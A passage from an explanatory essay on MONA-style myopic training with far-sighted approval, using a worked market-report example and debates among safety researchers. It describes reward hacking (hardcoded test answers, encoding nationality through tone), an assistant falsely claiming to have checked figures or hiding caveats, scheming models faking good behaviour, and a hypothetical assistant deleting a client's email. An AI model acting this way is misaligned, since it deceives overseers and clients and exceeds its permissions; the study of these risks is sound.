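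It would be convenient if a longer horizon always brought in more total reward, because developers could then treat M as a dial between safety and performance. Farquhar and colleagues give a counterexample with three steps and a single choice between an upper and a lower path. The agent that looks one step ahead takes the upper path and ends with 91. The agent that looks two steps ahead takes the lower path and ends with −91. Rewards like these would produce that result:

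| Path | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Sum after one step | Sum after two | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper | 1 | −10 | 100 | 1 | −9 | 91 |
| Lower | −1 | 10 | −100 | −1 | 9 | −91 |

The one-step agent is lucky because the path that looks better at first is also better in the end. An agent could also get lucky with a hack. Perhaps wording that hides the caveat reads more smoothly, and the overseer approves of smooth prose. MONA would then reinforce the misleading draft for its style, and the client's higher reward would follow even though the training didn't aim at it.

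For this reason, Farquhar and colleagues could not prove that short-sighted training rules out any particular class of multi-step hacks. They consider accidental hacks much less dangerous than ones that training searches for, because a bad strategy that looks good over a long period is hard to find by chance. That seems reasonable for elaborate schemes, but less so for simple ones like the misleading draft, where one property of an action serves both purposes.

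### Winning approval within one step

Under MONA, an action can still directly affect its own approval, so training still rewards anything that makes the action look good to the overseer at the time of scoring. Suppose the assistant skips the check and attaches a note claiming that it checked every figure. If the overseer believes the note, it gives the draft an approval of 9. Skipping the check takes no time, so the total stays at 9, compared with 8 for an honest check, and training would favor the lie.

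Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this incentive when they discuss the theorem. The agent has reason to make a human rater believe that an action will turn out well, but no reason to influence the rater now in order to get better scores later. For example, training rewards flattery that raises the current action's score, but not flattery that only makes the rater more generous in later steps.

The coding experiment also produced a single-step hack. The agent sometimes wrote a program that checked for each expected test and returned the matching answer. This hack did not require special tests, so MONA offered no protection against it. Farquhar and colleagues note in their blog post that the hack did not earn the highest reward, because it made the programs long and the team penalized length.

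They consider it progress if only single-step hacks remain. They assume that people can judge a single action more easily than a long series of actions, which might lead into unfamiliar situations or tamper with later evaluations. They also assume that a single action can do less damage, since developers can choose the size of a step. They recommend steps small enough for an overseer to evaluate accurately, and well below the size at which one step could do unacceptable harm.

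Both assumptions are less likely to hold for a very capable agent. It may be able to mislead an expert in a single message, and Farquhar and colleagues concede that safe steps might have to be very short and that there is no clear way to know how short. Asking the agent to explain its actions can help overseers recognize a good plan they would otherwise have missed, but it also gives the agent another way to persuade them.

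### Incentives and goals

Theorem 3.1 concerns the training objective, so it does not establish what goals a trained policy will have. Farquhar and colleagues write that MONA "just removes the incentive from RL" to carry out multi-step hacks and does not guarantee that a policy will avoid them. They add that if developers succeed in giving a model a "character", it might lead the model to pursue hacks that reinforcement learning never encouraged.

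Their blog post describes two other ways this could go wrong. Each step toward a disastrous multi-step hack might happen to look best to the overseer. Or the agent might reason about its own goals and situation and take a step that commits its future selves to those goals. For example, an assistant that had somehow come to care about accurate reports could leave instructions in the draft for the copy of itself that would ship it. Training doesn't reward this, but it doesn't penalize it either if the overseer would score the draft the same with or without the instructions.

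Farquhar and colleagues expect some pressure against opaque plans of this kind, because carrying them out will probably reduce the agent's immediate reward. How much this helps depends on the size of the reduction, which might be very small if the agent's goal usually leads to actions the overseer rates highly.

The experiments do not settle whether the policies took on their overseer's goals, because they measured only hacking. Swapping nationalities had little effect on the MONA agent's decisions, but a policy could produce that result by caring about fair lending, by trying to predict the label from the neutral summary it was given, or merely by having picked up a habit of looking at cash flow. In the simplest version of Camera Dropbox, the policy is only a table listing the best action for each position, so it makes little sense to ask whether it has goals. To tell whether a policy had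 taken on its overseer's aim, the researchers would have had to test it where that aim and the expected approval called for different actions, and none of the three experiments did this.

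## What changes when approval depends on what actually happened?

The proof that MONA gives no incentive to set up later steps assumes that the overseer scores each step without seeing where it led. An overseer of the market report might instead wait to score a draft until the client has replied, or try the draft on a simulated client first. Both are examples of *outcome-dependent approval*, which depends partly on real or simulated events after the step. This approval is likely to be more accurate than a guess made in advance, but it can also bring back the incentives that MONA removes.

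### Six ways to construct approval

Farquhar and colleagues list six ways to construct approval, in roughly decreasing order of safety. They differ in how much information about consequences reaches the score:

1. The overseer predicts how they would finish the task themselves, and approves of a step if it would help them do so. The only consequences that count are those the overseer can foresee from their own plan. This is one of the safest options, but it gives no credit for a step that the overseer wouldn't know how to follow up.
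2. The overseer predicts how useful the step will be if the agent carries on, without seeing what the agent does next. This allows more strategies, because people can often judge a plan that they couldn't have devised or carried out. The main MONA experiments used approval of this kind, and Farquhar and colleagues expect it to be the right choice in many cases.
3. The overseer asks a better predictor, such as a research team or a prediction market, in which traders bet on what will happen. No results enter the score, but consequences that the overseer doesn't understand can. In the loan task, traders might notice that a summary hints at the applicant's nationality and correctly predict a high reward. The overseer would then approve of the summary without knowing why it was going to do well.
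4. The overseer finishes the task in an accurate simulator or in the real world, and bases the approval on the reward they earn. A result now enters the score, but it comes from the overseer's later actions and not the agent's. The agent gains nothing by preparing a hack that the overseer would never complete, but it can gain by nudging the overseer into completing one unawares.
5. The agent finishes the task in a simulator, and the overseer scores the step by what happens there. The agent's own later behavior now affects the score. With a perfect simulator, the incentives would resemble those of ordinary training. Real simulators leave things out, and the agent has no incentive to exploit whatever is missing.
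6. The agent finishes the task in the real environment, and the overseer calculates the approval from the final reward just as ordinary reinforcement learning would. The two methods are then equivalent.

In the market report example, basing approval on the real outcome recreates ordinary training. Suppose the overseer sets the approval for a draft at 0.9 times the reward that the client later gives. A checked draft in plain wording gets 9, and a checked draft that hides the awkward caveat gets 10.8. Subtracting 1 for the time spent checking leaves 8 and 9.8, the same totals as under ordinary training. The agent still learns each step only from that step's reward, but the overseer has now included the client's later reward in it.

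Farquhar and colleagues accept prediction markets, tournaments and entire research projects as sources of approval, since none of them uses the actual outcome of the agent's action. But a sufficiently accurate forecast has nearly the same effect as the outcome, which is why they also warn about the traders in the loan example. The MONA team was later stricter, saying that an overseer should not consult a highly accurate predictor and then rate the future it describes. On this view, a consequence should count only if a trusted person can imagine how the step would bring it about.

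### Waiting to see what happens

Ngo used the name "semi-myopia" for training in which the overseer watches a whole episode and then scores each step separately, and he saw a practical advantage in it. When an agent sends an email, the overseer may not be able to tell whether it was a good one until the reply arrives. In ordinary training, the overseer can score the email 0 and reward the agent later, and the algorithm will pass some of the credit back to the email. In myopic training, the overseer has to judge the email at once, but semi-myopia lets them wait for the reply.

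In a debate with Ngo, Shah suggested this kind of delayed scoring as a way to keep myopic training competitive. Ngo objected that a series of actions might manipulate the overseer into thinking that the resulting situation was wonderful. The overseer would then approve of all the actions when scoring them afterwards, and training would reinforce the whole series. Shah agreed that anyone worried about manipulation over a certain number of actions shouldn't let the episode run that long before scoring.

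Showing the overseer only the immediate result of each action is much less risky. Shah later recommended this for agents that operate a computer, where the result might be the page that opens after a click, because it would prevent many silly mistakes. It also fits MONA's incentive theorem, which allows the agent to have an incentive to control the situation its action directly produces. If the overseer sees only that situation, the approval still doesn't depend on any later step.

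### A frozen model finishes the task

Farquhar and colleagues tested outcome-dependent approval in the loan task. They gave the agent's summary to a frozen model, which made the decision in the agent's place, and used the reward for that decision as the approval. They still trained the agent one step at a time. Because the frozen model never learns, the agent could not develop a private code with its future self, which might seem to rule out multi-step hacking.

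The hack came back quickly, as the agent learned to convey nationality through the summary's tone and the frozen model's decisions varied with that tone. Changing only the nationality in an application now changed the decisions, though it had hardly affected them when a language model rated the summary without seeing any decision.

The rewards explain why. A neutral summary allows an average reward of at most 0.4. A summary whose tone gives away the nationality can raise that toward 1, and under this scheme the approval for the summary includes the increase. The causal diagram now has a path from the summary through the frozen model's decision to the approval. The frozen model would reject a loan with a gloomy summary anyway, so it doesn't need to understand the scheme.

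Freezing the second model limited the agent to cues that an untrained model already responds to, so the agent could not develop its own cues as it had under ordinary training.

A fixed policy that finishes the task is not always so easy to exploit. In the Camera Dropbox grid world, approval also depended on how a fixed policy would finish, but that policy aimed to deliver only one box, so blocking the camera would not have changed what it did. The frozen loan model was easy to influence, and the labels in the data rewarded discrimination. The danger therefore depends on whether the agent can influence whoever or whatever finishes the task and whether the final reward is sound, and developers can't be sure of either in the cases MONA is meant for.

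### Step scores learned from results

Some common training methods already give each step a far-sighted score of its own. In *actor-critic* training, one part of the system, the actor, chooses actions, while another, the critic, estimates how much reward is still to come. The algorithm scores an action by comparing the critic's estimates before and after it:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

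Here r_t is the immediate reward, V is the critic's estimate, s_t is the situation the agent acts in and s_{t+1} is the next one. If δ (delta) is positive, the action turned out better than expected, and the algorithm makes it more likely. The formula closely resembles MONA's immediate reward plus an estimate of improved prospects.

Here the critic instead learns its estimates from rewards the agent has collected. Suppose the assistant always checks the figures but hides the caveat in half of its drafts. The critic learns from past clients that a plain draft is worth 10 and a misleading one 12. The situation before drafting is then worth 8.9, the average of 8 for the plain draft and 9.8 for the misleading one. The misleading draft scores −1 + 0.9 × 12 − 8.9 = 0.9, and the plain one scores −0.9. Training therefore favors the misleading draft at the drafting step, before this report's client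 has seen it.

MONA's coding experiment also used a model that estimated value. But for MONA, the team cut each episode into one-step pieces before updating the policy, so that model had no later rewards to learn from.

Developers can also train a separate model to grade individual steps. Math-Shepherd, a method from 2024, does this for mathematical solutions without human labels. It takes a partial solution, has a language model finish it several times, and scores the latest step by whether any attempt reaches the right answer or by how often the attempts do. If six of eight attempts succeed, the step might score 0.75. A reward model then learns to predict these scores. A related approach scores the change in the chance of success, which is an advantage in the sense used earlier. A step that raises the chance from 0.5 to 0.75 scores 0.25.

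Farquhar and colleagues exclude Math-Shepherd and similar methods as sources of approval, because those methods base their step scores on outcomes. Scoring steps this way may do little harm in mathematics, where a correct answer is most of what developers want, although a faulty argument that happens to reach the right number also gets credit. The same method can score an agent's clicks or messages, but the final reward in those tasks is often less reliable. If clients give higher rewards to reports that hide a caveat, a model that predicts those rewards will score misleading drafts highly. Its scores would look much like those of a far-sighted overseer.

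These methods also change what knowledge training rewards. When the approval is an overseer's forecast, the assistant does best by predicting the overseer, including the overseer's mistakes about clients. An assistant scored on results does best by predicting the clients themselves, and can score higher by learning things about them that no overseer had in mind. Only this second kind of training rewards the assistant for knowing more than the overseer about the consequences of its actions. Neither kind settles whether the assistant will care about clients for their own sake.

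### Overseers learn from experience too

A human overseer who never sees the outcome of the step they are scoring may still have seen the outcomes of many similar steps. Christiano discussed this with Wei Dai, another writer on AI safety, who asked why the overseer couldn't give a low rating to any action whose rationale they didn't understand. Christiano answered that some actions work well for reasons that are very hard to discover, and an agent that isn't allowed to use them will lose out to one that is. But if the overseer accepts such an action because it has worked before, the agent may know something about it that the overseer doesn't.

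Christiano's example was an AI that protects him from attack and earns a high reward whenever he seems not to have been attacked. Training might then lead the AI to disable his means of detecting an attack. Dai pointed out that people can make this mistake without any AI. Someone with an imperfect detector might try various ways to protect a network, find one that happens to mislead the detector, and use it more because it seems to work.

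Christiano conceded that overseers sometimes approve of an action because "stuff like X has had good consequences in the past". He thought such reasoning was too important to leave out, and accepted that it can bring the same risks to approval-directed agents even when the overseer hasn't seen how the action in question turned out. As a remedy, he was working toward an overseer who knows everything relevant that the agent knows, but he thought it far from obvious how to guarantee that.

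In the market report task, the overseer might notice over several months that clients prefer drafts in a certain smooth style, and start to approve of that style. The overseer may not realize that clients like these drafts because the caveats are easy to miss. No single draft is scored on its own outcome, so the MONA theorem still holds for each one. Over the whole of training, though, the overseer is learning from outcomes what to approve, as the critic would, but slowly and from a small sample. The amount of harm probably depends on whether the overseer asks why the drafts succeed before rewarding more of them.

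With an AI overseer, the same process could be much faster. A commenter under the MONA blog post suggested letting a weaker, trusted model make the decisions and learn from their results, while a stronger model earned reward for advice that the weaker one approved. A member of the team replied that, with enough training, the stronger model would suggest exactly the actions that maximize reward and the weaker one would carry them out. With only a little training, the pair would end up somewhere in between, with no guarantee of where.

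### The novel written one paragraph at a time

Ngo described another way for later events to influence approval, which requires no memory of past results. In the example, an agent writes bestselling novels one paragraph at a time, so that no single step gives it enough room to manipulate anyone. It plans a series of paragraphs that make a good novel and also contain pro-AI propaganda. To judge well how promising the first paragraph is, the overseer has to predict the paragraphs that will follow, and so imagines the propaganda. This sways them a little, they score the first paragraph slightly higher, and training reinforces the planning that produced it.

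The overseer might try to predict only that there will be propaganda, not what it will say. Ngo replied that the propaganda could be part of what makes the book sell, and that the overseer would have to analyze it closely to find out.

This led Ngo to a dilemma about how accurate the overseer's forecasts should be. If they are detailed enough to recreate the manipulative text, that text can affect the overseer's approval. If they are less detailed, the overseer can't reward plans whose success depends on that much detail, and the agent won't be competitive. Ngo thought it unlikely that forecasts could be accurate enough to evaluate useful plans but not to recreate manipulation, because engineering usually depends on precise details more than persuasion does. For example, an overseer who wants a rocket must be able to see the value of particular nuts and bolts months before anyone needs them.

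Farquhar and colleagues mostly accept the loss of performance. They aim to keep the agent to strategies that experts can understand, even though this excludes some excellent ones. They also found that rough foresight from the overseer can be enough, as in the coding task, where the overseer ignored test coverage. In 2020, Shah replied to Ngo that the overseer could be more capable than the agent, for instance because several AI systems help a human judge. The agent could then outperform people without outperforming its overseer. Ngo said he had already been assuming a more intelligent overseer.

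The rocket may be less of a problem than it seems, because the overseer can approve a design first and later approve bolts that match it, without having to predict every bolt at the start. Each judgment then relies on work the overseer has already checked, and the agent supplies the detail. This works only if the overseer can tell a good design from a bad one, and it would not help with a novel whose appeal depends on the exact wording. No MONA experiment required an overseer to forecast a long and detailed plan, so Ngo's claim about the middle level of accuracy remains untested.

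### Learning the approval from examples

Heath replaced the perfect overseer in Camera Dropbox with two simple statistical models trained on moves from sampled episodes. One estimated the probability that a move came from an episode of intended behavior, and the other the probability that it came from an episode of hacking. Approval was the first probability minus the second. This approval contained information about outcomes, but that information came from earlier episodes, much like a human overseer's experience.

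Heath varied the optimization horizon, the number of examples and the method of adjusting the estimated probabilities. None of the runs with learned approval brought back the frequent hacking seen in ordinary training. In the best run, the agent did not hack, but it delivered one box as intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% with the perfect overseer.

The absence of hacking is weak evidence of safety, because the agent had hardly learned to do anything. The best run lasted 1,536 training steps and the longest 3,072, compared with about a million in the original experiment. An episode can take up to 50 moves, so if each training step is one move, the best run covered only about 31 full-length episodes. Most settings were run only once, so we can't tell how much their results vary by chance. Heath acknowledges all this and notes that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity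 to hack. With more training, the agent might have learned the intended behavior or started to block the camera.

The design also gave the overseer help that a real overseer might not have. Training a model to recognize hacking requires correctly labeled examples of hacking, but MONA is meant to work when nobody can recognize it.

### The case for hindsight

Approval that ignores outcomes also has a weakness, because it rewards whatever looks good at the time. In 2025, Liang and other researchers proposed using hindsight to reduce sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to tell users what they want to hear. In their method, overseers see a simulated outcome of the AI's action before rating it. A flattering answer may be pleasant to read, but it is less impressive after the overseer sees the user act on it and regret it.

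The market report task has a similar problem, in which the assistant falsely claims to have checked. The scores below compare an overseer who judges the draft in advance with one who waits for the client's reward and discounts it by 0.9. Both include a deduction for checking when the assistant did check.

| Draft | Score in advance | Score with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Checked, plainly worded | 8 | 8 |
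| Unchecked, with a false claim of checking | 9 | 3.6 |
| Checked, with the caveat hidden | 8 | 9.8 |

An overseer who judges with hindsight catches the false claim, because wrong figures disappoint the client. But this overseer also makes hiding the caveat the assistant's best choice, because the client is pleased with the result. So each overseer corrects one problem and leaves the assistant with a reason to cause the other.

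Farquhar and colleagues think foresight is the safer choice for future systems that far exceed human abilities. They would deal with flattery, false claims and other single-step hacks by other means, such as tools that help people evaluate an AI's work. Their loan experiment supports the concern about hindsight, but it covers only one task, which they built to make multi-step hacking likely. For today's chatbots, where flattery is a more common problem than elaborate plans, hindsight may well prevent more harm than it causes.

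The assistant's incentive to mislead also depends on how the client is simulated. If the simulated client reads every caveat, the assistant gains nothing by hiding one, and wrong figures still count against it. A simulation based closely on real clients would bring back the reward for misleading them.

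## What might the policy be computing when it earns high approval?

Training strengthens or weakens actions according to their scores, so any internal process that picks the same actions earns the same reward. At the drafting step of the market report, checking the figures scores 8 and skipping the check scores about 4. At least four different processes would lead the assistant to check:

1. A *habit policy* repeats what has won approval in similar situations. This request looks like earlier ones, so the assistant checks, without estimating anything about the client or the overseer.
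2. A *score predictor* estimates how the overseer will rate each option and takes the one with the highest total. It expects totals of 8 for checking and 4 for skipping, so it checks.
3. A *faithful planner* forecasts what each option leads to and ranks the results by the overseer's aims. Correct figures would please the client at the next step, which makes checking worth 8, while wrong figures would make skipping worth only 3.6.
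4. An *independent planner* makes the same forecast but ranks the results by a preference of its own that has so far coincided with approval. Suppose it prefers accurate reports to be in circulation. Checking makes an accurate report more likely, so it checks.

They can behave differently when circumstances change. The client might need rough figures within the hour, as in the earlier example. Or the overseer might wrongly believe a colleague has already checked the figures, and so give an approval of 9 either way.

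| Situation | Habit policy | Score predictor | Faithful planner | Independent planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary request | Checks | Checks | Checks | Checks |
| Client needs rough figures fast | Checks | Skips | Skips | Checks |
| Overseer thinks the check is done | Checks | Skips | Checks | Checks |

The habit policy would act differently if its training had included such cases. The score predictor inherits its foresight from the overseer, whereas both planners have long-term goals. The faithful planner has the same goal as the overseer.

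A real system could combine these, with habits for routine requests and forecasts for unfamiliar ones. Shah thought that people mostly work this way.

### Planning helps under either kind of training

Ngo argues that if planning helps an agent trained in the ordinary way, it also helps one trained myopically on the matching action values. This is one reason to expect the policy to plan. For example, both agents would benefit from working out how a client would react to wrong figures.

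Ngo thought this was clearest in Q-learning, where the agent learns to estimate each action's value. In ordinary training, the estimates start out wrong and settle at 8 for checking and 3.6 for skipping as information about the client's reaction propagates back to the drafting step. In myopic training with perfect approval, they settle at the same values.

But an agent that has stored those numbers doesn't need to forecast anything. It can look up the larger one, which is little more than a habit.

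The two agents also learn differently. Shah pointed out that in ordinary Q-learning, the estimate for one step depends on estimates for later steps that are still changing. With fixed approval scores, the agent only has to learn to match the scores it receives. Ngo agreed that if developers merely converted approval into an equivalent reward, the myopic learner would do better, since the ordinary one would have to work out which earlier actions deserved credit. Myopic training may therefore make it easier for an agent to succeed by relying on habits or predicting scores, even if both kinds of training favor the same final behavior.

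### Copying the overseer or pursuing the overseer's goal

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, replied to Ngo that an agent might do well on long tasks just by trying to match a trusted overseer as closely as possible. He had in mind HCH, an idealized person who can consult copies of themselves, who can in turn consult further copies. HCH would think about the long run when answering a question, so an agent that copied its answers would benefit from that foresight without needing a long-term goal of its own.

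Hubinger distinguished this kind of imitation from approval. In approval training, the overseer judges how well the agent's action will work. In imitation training, the overseer produces their own answer and the agent's score depends on how close its answer comes, so the overseer never judges how well the agent's action would work.

The difference matters when the assistant skips the check but claims in an attached note to have done it. Approval training can reward the note, but imitation training penalizes it because an honest overseer wouldn't have written it. Hubinger considered imitation a counterexample to Ngo's argument that myopic training doesn't prevent manipulation of the overseer. Ngo called this reasonable in theory, but he didn't expect the imitation scheme to be competitive with other methods.

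Ngo also compared two models that myopic training might produce when HCH is pursuing some goal X. The first tries to be as close to HCH as possible at the current step, which involves reasoning about how HCH would pursue X. The second just pursues X. He asked what feature of myopic training would select the first model over the second, and admitted he was still confused about how much they differ.

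Hubinger gave an example elsewhere in the discussion that suggests a partial answer. If an agent has an odd habit, a model that imitates the agent will reproduce it, while a model that directly optimizes the agent's reward won't. Suppose the overseer rounds every figure to one decimal place, which makes no difference to the client. An assistant that copies the overseer will round too, but one that only wants a satisfied client might not, in which case imitation training would favor the copier.

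This pressure comes entirely from the overseer's quirks and mistakes. The better the overseer pursues the goal, the less the scores differ between an assistant that copies the overseer and one that pursues the goal. Even with a quirky overseer, training might produce an assistant that pursues the goal and has also learned a rule about rounding.

Abram Demski, another AI safety researcher, thought it misleading to say that a system "myopically" imitates a non-myopic one. He saw no significant difference between ordinary Q-learning and one-step imitation of a Q-learner. He thought a useful definition of myopic training had to support Shah's claim that small errors in approval are unlikely to cause catastrophes. Whether the claim held would depend on how errors spread. Independent errors in HCH's answers to different questions would be tolerable, but a wrong conclusion about human values that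 passed from copy to copy and influenced many other answers would be as dangerous as an error in an ordinary reward. Demski wasn't sure how to turn this into a definition.

Hubinger accepted that the two training setups were equivalent but thought they could still produce different thinking inside the model. He cared more about myopic thinking than myopic training, and found it plausible that non-myopic training could produce a myopic thinker. Shah suggested that the real disagreement was about whether myopic training is likely to lead to myopic thinking, which Shah, Ngo and Demski doubted.

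In a later discussion, Hubinger was pessimistic about imitation without further safeguards. He said that a model trained to behave like a trusted person would probably be an independent planner, with its own objective that happened to produce similar behavior. A critic argued that predicting a far-sighted person requires understanding distant consequences, and that a model with this understanding is liable to have values about them. Hubinger agreed that this was the default but said it was not inevitable. He believed that there are fairly simple agents that only imitate, and that the hardest part would be getting training to produce one.

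### Predicting what people approve of

A score predictor can also go wrong by misjudging its overseer, though Christiano argued that agents guided by their users' approval are robust to many errors. Even an agent with a very vague understanding of people, he reasoned, could guess that they wouldn't approve of an action that kills them.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of advanced AI, disagreed. By Christiano's account, he objected that a system that predicts humans might generalize that they approve of whatever maximizes expected utility, a numerical measure of how good the outcomes are. The system would have to fill in the details of that utility itself and might get them wrong. It could also make decisions differently from people or start from different beliefs. If it calculated that a terrible and irreversible action had the highest expected utility, it would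 predict approval and take that action.

Such an agent would be a score predictor with a planner inside it. In the market report task, the assistant might learn that the overseer approves of whatever makes the client happiest, a rule that could fit every draft the overseer has scored. If the assistant later got access to the client's email, it might predict that the overseer would approve of deleting a message that contradicts the report.

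Christiano wasn't impressed by the objection. The prediction that people would approve of their own deaths is objectively bad, he argued, and looks comically bad to a human. He saw the question as how hard it would be for the system to notice that the prediction was bad, or at least uncertain. He allowed that this might seem easy to us partly because we are humans predicting humans, but he still felt good about his original argument.

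An example from Shah's debate with Ngo supports Christiano here. Most people reject killing one person to give their organs to five others, and Shah doubted that they usually reach this view by predicting and rating outcomes. A large set of human judgments would include many cases like this. A simple rule about maximizing utility would fit them badly, so training on them would push a system toward something more complicated.

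Ryan Carey, replying to Christiano, pointed out that a system that optimizes is more exposed to mistakes than one that picks from the actions people normally take. Suppose the assistant is considering 1,000 drafts. It correctly predicts that 999 will score no more than 9, but wrongly predicts that the remaining one will score 12. If it picked at random, it would choose the bad draft once in a thousand times, but if it picks the draft with the highest predicted score, it chooses the bad one every time.

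During training, the overseer's actual score would correct this error. The risk comes from options that first appear after training, when nobody may be scoring the assistant's choices. An assistant that relies on habits faces less of this risk because it doesn't search for the option with the highest predicted score.

### Which agents must contain a model of the world?

Both planners need a way to forecast consequences. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned a model of its environment, meaning estimates of how likely each action is to lead from one situation to another. The proof covers environments that the agent can fully observe, with a finite number of situations, all reachable from one another, and probabilities that don't change over time.

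An outsider can extract the agent's model by giving it either-or goals and watching which option it chooses. Suppose a plainly worded report has a 70% chance of pleasing a client, and the agent will send one to each of ten clients. Before starting, it must commit to pleasing either at most r clients or more than r. The chance of pleasing at most six is 35%, and at most seven is 62%. A perfect agent will therefore choose "more than r" when r is six or lower and switch to "at most r" when r reaches seven. An outsider who sees the switch at seven estimates the probability as (7 − 0.5)/10 = 0.65, close to the true 0.7.

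Longer goals give better estimates. If P is the true probability and P̂ (P-hat) the estimate, then

$$\left|\hat{P} - P\right| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

Here n is the largest number of sub-goals the agent can handle in sequence. The agent's chance of achieving any goal of that length must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Ten reports correspond to 21 sub-goals, because the agent makes one commitment and then, for each report, has to reach the right situation and get the right result. With P = 0.7 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.15 for 21 sub-goals and 0.05 for 201.

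The result doesn't depend on how the agent was trained. Richens and colleagues tried a simpler method of extracting a world model on agents in a random environment with 20 situations and 5 actions. The average error was 0.17 for the least experienced agents with short goals, and 0.03 for the most experienced agents with long ones. But they had built these agents with an explicit world model, so the experiment tested whether the method could recover it. The experiment did not test whether agents built without a world model develop one during training.

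Two later papers relax some of the assumptions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that sometimes act at random and can't observe everything, and requires them to master fewer goals. The result in *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) requires agents to do well only on average across a set of test goals.

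#### The exception for one-step goals

Richens and colleagues also prove that the result fails for agents whose goals must all come true immediately after their next action. Even a perfect policy for such goals puts no limit on any single probability, because every policy is optimal in a world where all actions have the same effects, whatever those effects are. The policy may show that one action works at least as well as another, but not how well either works. Nayebi agrees that one-step goals don't require an accurate world model, because a trivial policy can be enough when steps don't need coordinating.

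MONA seems to fall under this exception. If we treat the overseer's approval as the immediate result of an action, the policy has a one-step goal each time it acts. It only has to identify the action the overseer will rate highest.

However, the exception covers only policies that can achieve nothing beyond one-step goals, not every policy that is rewarded one step at a time. The main theorem depends on what an agent can achieve, and perfect far-sighted approval can make a myopically trained policy optimal over many steps. If an overseer gave perfect approval for all the either-or goals, the trained policy would succeed at them, and its choices would reveal a world model.

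In that case, the information about the world could come from the overseer. An overseer who knew that plain reports please 70% of clients would approve of switching at seven, and the policy could learn to do so without forecasting any client's reaction. If the overseer mistakenly believed the figure was 90%, the policy would learn to switch at nine, and the outsider's estimate would be 0.85. The extracted model would reflect the overseer's mistake.

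We therefore can't tell from the theorem which of the four processes the policy uses. A long list of habits that covers every goal contains the same information as a planner's forecasts. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that they prove the policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses it to plan. Their method also requires the outsider to know which goal the agent is pursuing, so it can't by itself reveal what an independent planner prefers.

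The assistant in the market report task may not need a full world model, because it has only one goal. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) studies how much an optimal policy for a single goal reveals about its environment. It reveals some information, because each policy is optimal in only a small subset of possible environments. For example, if an optimal assistant always checks its figures, we can infer that checking is worthwhile, but not how often clients notice errors.

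### What could favor one solution?

Whether a policy relies on habits probably depends most on the range of tasks. A policy that only drafts similar reports can rely on a few habits, but one that also handles negotiations, budgets and software would need far more. As Nayebi notes, no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must make distinctions its goals never test. Varied training therefore makes forecasting more useful. It also creates more situations in which an independent planner would lose approval by acting on its own preference, although a preference that matches approval in every training task would still go unnoticed.

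Turner doubted that many separately predicted approval judgments would combine into a dangerous policy. Ngo replied that the judgments aren't separate, because the overseer judges every action by whether it leads to the same outcome. If a policy can already forecast, representing that outcome once and planning toward it might be simpler than storing a separate rule for every case.

But the simplest aim that fits the training feedback may not be the overseer's. Suppose the overseer wants accurate reports unless the client needs rough figures quickly or checking them costs too much. "Accurate reports" is a simpler aim. If training rarely included the exceptions, an independent planner with the simpler aim could earn almost the same reward as a faithful one, and it would have less to learn.

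A habit takes little computation to run, while a planner has to work through the consequences of each option. A score predictor may need even more computation than a planner if it has to forecast what the overseer would forecast about the client. It could also need less, since an overseer might judge drafts by a few visible features. Hubinger's best guess was that neural networks tend toward simple solutions, subject to a limit on how long those solutions take to run. This doesn't favor any of the four in general, because habits run quickly but may take up a lot of space, while planning can be slow but compact.

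When the overseer wrongly thinks the figures have already been checked, the score predictor earns 9 and the faithful planner only 8, so frequent mistakes of this kind would push the policy toward predicting the overseer. An overseer who is nearly always right creates much less of this pressure, but improving the overseer's accuracy could also make it harder to tell from the scores which process the policy has learned.

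Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* gives a reason to worry about independent planners. He thinks that training models to pursue long-term goals makes them more likely to develop goals that extend beyond the training episode, even if the episodes are short, as long as the training aims to induce long-term optimization. Far-sighted approval could make such goals more likely, since it rewards each step for its value to a longer plan.

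Carlsmith's main concern is schemers, models that fake good behavior in training to gain power later. Carlsmith also discusses the extra reasoning schemers have to do, which makes them less likely if training favors models that compute less. An independent planner avoids most of this extra reasoning as long as the overseer approves of the actions it already prefers, because it has nothing to hide in those cases.

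What the policy computes also depends on what the model learned before approval training. The small network in Camera Dropbox learned everything from its training on the grid, so it started with no ability to predict human reactions. A large language model has already learned some foresight from human writing, so it can probably predict a client's reaction and an overseer's rating before approval training begins. It has also learned to write as characters with long-term aims.

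Approval training may only need to make one of such a model's existing ways of thinking more common, since it doesn't have to build a planner from nothing. The easiest one to strengthen might not be the simplest to learn from scratch. If it turns out to be an independent preference, whether it persists will depend on how often it loses the model approval.

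## Would step-by-step training remove a long-term goal or leave it in place?

A preference about the future can survive approval training if acting on it rarely costs the policy any approval. Byrnes expects this to be the usual case. His argument, in *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA*, runs as follows:

1. To score well, the policy has to predict what the overseer will approve of. The overseer's beliefs about the future have some connection to the real future, so it helps the policy to form its own expectations about where its actions will lead.
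2. Those expectations correlate with approval, because steps that the policy expects to turn out well tend to be steps that the overseer rates highly.
3. The policy will therefore probably develop some desires about what happens after its next output, along with other desires.
4. Under normal circumstances, these desires help the policy do well on the next step, so training reinforces them.
5. Training corrects the policy only when it gives up approval now for the sake of something later. In a very unfamiliar situation, its desires and the overseer's approval may call for different actions. A capable policy could then succeed on its first attempt, before any correction arrives.

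Premise 3 is the weakest. The assistant in the market report task could forecast the client's reaction just to estimate its own score, without wanting the client to be pleased. Byrnes has in mind a kind of AI, which he thinks resembles the human brain, that imagines possible plans and has a learned critic rate them by what has accompanied reward in the past. There, the thought of a pleased client could easily become attractive in itself. Byrnes warns that his conclusions may not apply to language models. He also limits this worry to systems that do a lot of thinking within each step, such as an hour of brainstorming with a large notepad.

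He also compares an agent that cares only about its next score to an employee who writes every email believing that the world will end when they press Send, and that their boss will then judge the email at the gates of heaven. Even lazy and selfish people care a little about what happens next. But they weren't trained one step at a time, so they are weak evidence about a policy trained that way.

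### How small a preference can survive

Suppose the assistant now works on longer projects and picks the option with the highest total of

$$\text{approval} + w \times \text{forecast of success}$$

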